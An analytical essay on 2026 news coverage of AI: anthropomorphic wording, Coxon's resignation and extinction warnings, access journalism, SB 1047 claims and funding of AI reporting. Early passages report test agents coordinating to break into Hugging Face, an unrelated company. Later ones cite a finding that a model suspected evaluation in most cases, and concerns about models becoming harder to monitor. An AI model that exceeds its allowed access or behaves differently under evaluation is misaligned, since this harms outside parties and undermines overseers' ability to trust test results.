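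In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli says she has lost count of the stories about rogue agents. She compares the break-in to a young relative getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi to play a game, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. More seriously, she argues that when journalists describe AI products in the companies' human terms, they help to hide the responsibility of the people who designed the flaws.

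The comparison weakens her argument, because the child wanted something and understood how to get it. If the agents were like the child, a reporter would need verbs like "want" and "understand" to describe them. The child also used a password that the hotel gives to its guests, while the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their test.

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected objections from three people who work for AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving, and said that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs clearly think, and that a definition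 of thinking is bad if it excludes a system able to solve the hardest open problems in mathematics. Landymore's full headline said they were upset to hear that AIs don't have feelings, but none of the three said that AIs have feelings, and Ball and Shevlin were defending the words "think" and "understand".

Their employers benefit when people think AI is clever, but their argument is sound. Nobody has shown that a language model feels anything, so newspapers should not write as if someone had. "Understand" raises a different question, though the Stylebook treated all four verbs alike. In ordinary use, the word often means only that someone can explain a thing and use it correctly, which current models frequently can.

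A stricter policy on wording can introduce errors. In June, Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie published a list of replacement phrases, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026). They would change "goal" to "success condition" and "AI agent" to "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They also advise writers to attribute actions to people, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". A reporter who applied that last rule mechanically to the break-in would write that OpenAI's staff used software to break into Hugging Face, which is false because nobody had asked for a break-in. "Success condition", however, suits METR's finding rather well because it directs attention to the people who set the test.

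*AI needs a new vocabulary* (Davis, 2026) warns that human terms can exaggerate a threat. Avoiding them can also make a threat seem smaller than it is. Readers need to know that the agents coordinated and what they were trying to find out, because such a security failure needs a different remedy from a random malfunction. Describing the agents' actions in human terms need not excuse OpenAI either. According to the Los Angeles Times, California's November lawsuit against the company alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

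### Coxon's resignation in the news

Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September, and within a day ABC and NBC were leading their evening news with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been making his claim in one form or another for some time. Reporters could add evidence, an explanation of how AI might kill people, and the opinion of someone who thought it wouldn't.

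The written reports were calmer than their critics suggest. The AP story, as MPR News ran it, replaced Coxon's "kill us all" with "threaten human life" and attributed the belief to "some" of the people developing AI, where he had written "the people building AI". AFP's report, published in The Straits Times as *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), explained technical terms such as "pretraining" and noted that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, a qualification missing from many headlines. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned similar earlier resignations and the stock market listings that both companies were preparing. Mills (2026) interviewed Coxon for Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Fortune also ran a commentary by its AI reporter Emily Forlini, *An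 ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

| Report | Evidence | How AI might kill people | Doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR News, from AP | Cites the summer's break-ins; Coxon didn't answer messages | Quotes him on systems that can "hack anything" and acquire power | None |
| The Straits Times, from AFP | Hubinger's support and his estimate | No explanation | None, though Hubinger calls current risk low |
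| Nolan | The break-ins and a survey of researchers | Says developers can't reliably control their models | None, though executives say stronger models usually obey better |
| Mills | Reports what Coxon had and hadn't seen | Says models are getting harder to monitor | None |
| Forlini | Demands documents and examples | No explanation | Two journalists, who object to the post's vagueness |

None of the five quotes anyone who argues that the danger is small. Even the two critics Forlini quotes, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, objected only that Coxon had named no specific wrongdoing. Leaving out doubters is the clearest failing in the coverage, and reporters could have fixed it with a phone call, since Marcus was publicly calling the five-year prediction absurd that month.

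Explanations of how AI might cause extinction were scarce too, though Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave one the next day. It said people could use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it, and mentioned help with biological and chemical weapons. It also said researchers "shook the world" by publicly acknowledging a chance of extinction, although the heads of three leading companies had signed a statement about that risk in 2023.

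Coxon's most important answer to Mills was that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He had worked there for only four months. Although he had mostly described in the interview what he feared would come next, the headline called him a whistleblower, and the article ended by saying that insiders like him were warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it".

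Forlini's commentary also misdescribed Coxon's equity. She wrote that he "gave up his shares", which she thought protected him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's flotation. Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, so he passed up a lot of money but never owned the shares. He also said he still held equity in OpenAI, a rival that was preparing to float too.

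Television interviewers sometimes asked weaker questions. According to Ball, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) spent seven minutes on a discussion with a Wall Street Journal reporter, but its title misstated the complaint. According to the programme's own description, Coxon had said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well and were racing anyway. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left Hubinger's ten-year limit out of its headline. The network put the doubts to experts more than two weeks later, on 27 September, in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

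Some coverage also blurred the time frames of these predictions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said that three researchers were warning of destruction "this decade". Coxon's post referred to the end of the decade, but Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because the survey's questions set no deadline and a researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking of the next century.

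Smaller mistakes were common. AP said the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. AFP's story put "playing with our lives" in quotation marks, although Coxon had written "gambling", as the same article showed further down. The story, published on 9 September, also dated a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist to 13 September. Nolan wrongly dated Coxon's post to Monday. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* valued Anthropic at $183bn, a year-old figure, although the company's flotation was by then expected to value it at nearly $2 trillion. Most of these errors would not mislead readers about AI, but they are signs of haste.

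### The critics' own claims

Forlini wanted "receipts": screenshots, emails and examples of executives ignoring warnings. That is a fair demand for Coxon's claims about what colleagues say in private, but no screenshot could prove a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. The summer's break-ins, which Marks had cited, were public evidence of a more limited kind. Forlini also complained that Coxon didn't say what the public should do. AFP had reported the day before that Coxon thought companies couldn't build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

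The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport raised a better question, which a reporter could have put to Coxon, about why his forecast should prove more accurate than an earlier one that failed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Newport's title is inaccurate, however, because Hubinger had given a warning and had not threatened anyone.

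Bode made the most serious accusation, writing that the press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone. None of the five reports in the table says so. They describe hacking, weak oversight and a future loss of control. AFP defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities exceed human intelligence, which doesn't require consciousness. The closest match to Bode's description is Coxon's remark to Axios that models "know when they're being tested". That is a claim about behaviour, which a model can show without being conscious, and others have since checked it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended,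 in 96% of cases.

Bode has a stronger case against the New York Times, which he says presented Coxon to its listeners as a whistleblower whose "rebellion" would "change everything". But he also wrote that nobody was slowing down, even though OpenAI had stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, as AFP reported. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Bode could reply that such pauses are trivial, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

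Bode also called the idea that software is recursively self-improving "documentably false". Other sceptics make a separate claim, that there is no evidence AI is speeding up AI research at all. AFP explained recursive self-improvement as AI designing and training its successor with little human involvement. Coxon had written that the companies were racing towards this, so Bode was refuting a claim Coxon hadn't made in his post.

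There is some evidence of a speed-up, despite claims that there is none. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Critics who wrote in September couldn't have read this, and it doesn't show that AI can do the work without people. Reporters also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

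## Do access to AI companies and outside funding bend the coverage?

Anthropic could redact METR's findings because the evidence belonged to Anthropic, and most reporters are in a weaker position than METR. AI companies hold the facts about their unreleased models, accidents and internal arguments. They also decide who gets an interview and who sees a new model before its launch. A reporter who annoys them may lose both, while competitors with better access get the story first. Critics call reporting that depends on the companies' goodwill "access journalism". Funding can create a similar dependence, and newsrooms short of money accept it from both AI companies and people who fear AI.

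A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a story is slanted. Proof would require an example of someone changing a story to please a company or donor, or a fair comparison of coverage with and without such ties. Vicsek and colleagues came closest when they found that articles quoting only people with a stake in the product were far more often positive. But the intended tone could have determined the choice of sources, since an editor who wants a positive piece about a new product has little reason to call a critic.

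### Karen Hao and OpenAI

Karen Hao, the first journalist to profile OpenAI, spent three days inside the company in August 2019, as she recalled in PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. Her article, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, described an organisation that preached openness and collaboration but was secretive and competitive. OpenAI was deeply unhappy with the article and refused to talk to her for three years, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*.

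OpenAI was also unhelpful with Hao's book, *Empire of AI* (2025). According to The Nation (2025), its communications team invited her to interview employees in San Francisco and then withdrew the invitation. Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate. Before the book came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had taken part in only two of the upcoming books about it, neither of them Hao's, and complained of people "so intent on twisting things".

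Hao bypassed the company and interviewed more than 260 people employed by OpenAI or close to it, according to Big Think. In *'Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell'* (2025), an interview for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, she described keeping a spreadsheet for each investigation that listed every source, whether they had replied, and the terms on which they would speak. She also said that many colleagues had left journalism for tech companies' communications teams, which is another way for the industry to influence reporters, though nobody has measured this influence.

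Hao's experience is good evidence that OpenAI shut out a critical reporter. It doesn't show that other reporters softened their stories to avoid the same treatment, and unwritten stories are hard to find. Independence from a company also doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to Wikipedia's article on *Empire of AI*, Hao acknowledged a factual error in November 2025 after the writer Andy Masley and others checked her work. A mix-up of units had exaggerated the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile, relative to that of local people, about a thousandfold.

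Altman did cooperate with Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, whose book *The Optimist* came out at the same time as Hao's. Reviewers found Hao's book darker, as one would expect if access makes writers kinder. But Hagey also reported that Altman had wrongly told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from a safety review. Altman may have chosen Hagey because he expected fairer treatment from her, so the difference between the books is weak evidence of how access affects a writer.

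Karl Bode thinks executives choose their interviewers for this reason. In *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he complained about stories that repeat a chief executive's promise without mentioning the executive's earlier broken promises or asking an academic whether the new one is plausible. It is easy to check whether a given story does this. Much of the coverage of Coxon's resignation had the same fault.

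Access may not be the main cause, however. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in the same article that newsrooms lack the time and money to check later whether a product worked. Newsrooms with those limits would keep rewriting company announcements even without access to the companies.

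Bode made an exception for the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, which he called excellent, though he thought it buried its main point. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the piece in April 2026, and it ran to 16,000 words, according to the podcast notes for Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. It drew on memos that OpenAI staff compiled, which the reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). Two of the staff were Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now run rival AI companies. They had first-hand knowledge as employees, which is a good reason to take the memos seriously, but both would now gain if OpenAI lost customers or staff. Reporters who work without a company's help usually rely on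 sources who have both inside knowledge and a stake in the story.

### Unnamed sources and Q*

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The board explained almost nothing else, and reporters spent the next five days calling anyone who might know more. On 22 November, just after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters's two unnamed sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. The discovery was connected with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough toward AGI.

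Reuters said it had not seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do. Other outlets were less careful. The Guardian's headline said that OpenAI "was working on advanced model so powerful it alarmed staff". The Verge quoted a person who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. That person was also unnamed, so readers had to choose between anonymous sources without knowing what any of them stood to gain. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86bn. Reports of a breakthrough might raise that price, or might scare buyers away if they suggested that the company's technology had frightened its board.

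Later accounts agree that the board removed Altman because it did not trust him. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in him and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in May 2024 that he had withheld information and misled the board, including about the company's safety processes. The two accounts differ over how much safety mattered, and OpenAI had an interest in playing it down, but neither gives Q* as the reason. Hagey's book and the memos in the New Yorker also suggest that doubts about Altman's honesty led to his removal.

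Q* was a real project. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September the company released the resulting model, o1. It works through a problem in steps before answering, and it started a line of reasoning models that has since greatly improved AI's ability in mathematics. The reporters who wrote that OpenAI had something important were therefore right, and earlier than almost anyone. Nobody has substantiated the more exciting claim that Q* got Altman fired.

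### Claims about SB 1047

Most of the sources with a stake in SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill, gave their names. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused a disaster. Y Combinator, a startup investor, claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their models. The bill did not make that a crime. At that point it required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which applies only to knowingly false statements. Lawmakers removed that provision in August, before the final vote.

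Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, made a subtler mistake in a Fortune commentary that month. She wrote that the bill would require a "kill switch" in every model above a certain size, and that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone could delete them at any time. By then the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. Her wider worry about open models was better founded, because a developer might still have been liable for harm done with a modified copy. Li had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which led the opposition to the bill.

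Fortune published a reply by Yoshua Bengio nine days later. Readers saw two famous scientists disagree, although a reporter could have settled the kill switch point by quoting the bill's definition of a shutdown. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared the claims with the bill's text. In September, just before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, they called the talk of jail a misrepresentation. TechCrunch was still having to explain the misrepresentation in October 2025.

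Supporters' claims and financial interests also deserved scrutiny. They often said the bill would affect only the biggest developers. That was roughly true of the final version, which covered models that cost more than $100m to train. But the version introduced in February had no minimum cost, and also covered any model expected to perform about as well as the largest ones, which a small company might one day build cheaply. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had an affiliate that sponsored the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. Pirate Wires, a publication friendly to technology investors, drew attention to this in July 2024, and Hendrycks then gave up his stake. The publication had its own reasons to investigate him, but its reporting was useful.

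### The Tarbell Center

Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the best-known funder of AI journalism. Transformer says that Hashim is one of Tarbell's leaders and that most of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Hashim was previously head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Transformer says that funders have no say in its stories and that it discloses the relationship when it reports on them.

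Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public grants database, lists about $26m in donations to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, provided 89% of it, and Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%. Moskovitz and Tallinn both worry about catastrophic AI risk, but both were also early investors in Anthropic, so their financial interests can conflict with their concern about risk.

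Tarbell's fellows spend three months in training and nine months in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, which lists CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review among past hosts. In October 2025, NBC News published a fellow's article about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported for Semafor that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, not about the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the article, was among Tarbell's donors, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

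NBC should have told its readers about this connection from the start. The institute contributed only $150,000, less than 1% of the total in Manifund's database, but readers can't judge whether a connection matters if they don't know about it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have found a mistake in the article, though, and it declined to comment when Semafor asked.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that a "strict firewall" separated the funding from the fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said their own editors supervised the fellows. Tani accepted that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic or positive about AI, but he thought editors should hesitate before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view, at a time when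 few people trust the media. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow itself, then ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. It had also accepted sponsorship from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. A media ethics specialist whom Tani asked about Tarbell declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

A firewall can't remove the influence that comes from choosing people. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, made this point in a note on the Semafor story. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article of June 2026, applied it to the grants Tarbell makes for single stories. A panel judges the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so somebody at Tarbell has a say in which stories get money, as somebody does in any grant programme. Dossier goes much further and calls the whole thing an influence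 operation, though it admits that there is no memo in which Tarbell tells reporters what to write.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined articles by the 2025 fellows and found that they often wrote about AI safety and regulation, and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists. But it gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are present harms that AI ethics scholars want covered, and none concerns extinction, so the examples offer little evidence that the funding led to more coverage of extinction risk.

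The *Examiner* also noted that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its fellow arrived. This suggests that the money's most likely effect is to increase the amount of AI coverage. A newsroom cutting staff can keep an AI reporter whose salary comes from elsewhere, so AI gets more coverage than editors would otherwise fund, even if every article is fair.

Some evidence suggests that the fellows are good at the job. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that the fellows had read the papers they asked about, raised critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with. But Hobbhahn was recommending a donation to Tarbell, and fellows write about his lab. There doesn't seem to be any study comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desk, which would test both his praise and the *Examiner*'s suspicion.

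Tarbell has since become much more ambitious. Tani reported in October that it would pay $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027 (*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). The first grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR. The subjects Tarbell wants covered include frontier AI companies, lobbying and accidents, but also AI's benefits and its effect on jobs (Roush, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, 2026).

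Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, none larger than $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newsroom can turn down $20,000 more easily than it can dismiss a team that depends on a grant of half a million dollars. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before, but Tarbell had just agreed to fund Roose's show.

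### Payments from AI companies

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that pays for investigative reporting, is more worried about money from the AI industry. Its article *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accused the industry of "capturing media through grantmaking" while pushing stories of extinction. The Center gives its own fellows up to $25,000 each to report on AI's present effects. The Center, where Hao leads a training programme for reporters, plainly has a point of view too, so anyone who distrusts Tarbell's fellows for that reason has the same reason to question the Center's.

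OpenAI is the most visible corporate donor. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* reported that in July 2026 the company promised the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, another $5m plus $3m in credits for its products, on top of the $5m and $5m in credits it promised in 2023. In September it added $5m in cash and $5m in credits to the AI fellowships of the Lenfest Institute, which also supports local news, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). Those commitments total $28m, slightly more than Tarbell has ever received, though the credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value. The separate OpenAI Foundation also made community journalism one of three priorities for a $50m fund, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), and the fund's grantees need not use any particular company's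 tools.

Most of this funding pays for newsrooms to use AI, for instance to translate articles, analyse data or raise money. American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* presents the work as proof that journalists can apply AI responsibly, a message OpenAI would like people to hear. Werdmuller (2026), who took part as ProPublica's technology director, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt pressure to be less careful about AI. His experience concerned the use of AI tools, so we can't infer from it whether a grateful newsroom would investigate OpenAI less eagerly.

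OpenAI pays for reporters more directly at Axios. In January 2025 it agreed to three years of funding for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Nieman Lab said this was the first time OpenAI had directly funded newsrooms, and counted 19 publishers and news organisations with ties to the company. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, had earlier mocked media companies for "begging OpenAI and Google for money". He wouldn't disclose the amount, which he called significant, but said that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI. Axios discloses the deal under its report on the July grant, and it gave Coxon's warnings some of the most alarming headlines of any outlet. A suspicious reader might say those headlines suited OpenAI because Coxon had just left Anthropic, its main rival, but his warning covered both companies.

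Publishers also sell OpenAI the right to use their articles, but outlets covered by these licensing deals have still published some of the harshest reporting on the company. Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker, signed a deal in August 2024, less than two years before the magazine published its investigation of Altman. The Atlantic had a deal when it ran an extract from Hao's book, and the Wall Street Journal's owner had one when the paper ran an extract from Hagey's. Three prominent examples can't rule out a subtler effect on smaller stories, or at outlets that need the money more. Other publishers have the opposite conflict of interest. The New York Times, for example, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives it a financial reason to portray the company as a lawbreaker.

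In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a media company that produces a daily live talk show about technology. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) took the purchase as a sign that OpenAI wanted to shape the public conversation about AI. OpenAI announced that the show would report to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane said the contract guaranteed editorial independence, and Altman wrote that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argued that an owner who pays the salaries and can replace the staff can't promise free reporting. Martin Peers of The Information, quoted by KQ2, thought the promise was irrelevant because he couldn't imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI in the first place. If he is right, comparing the show before and after the sale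 would reveal little difference.
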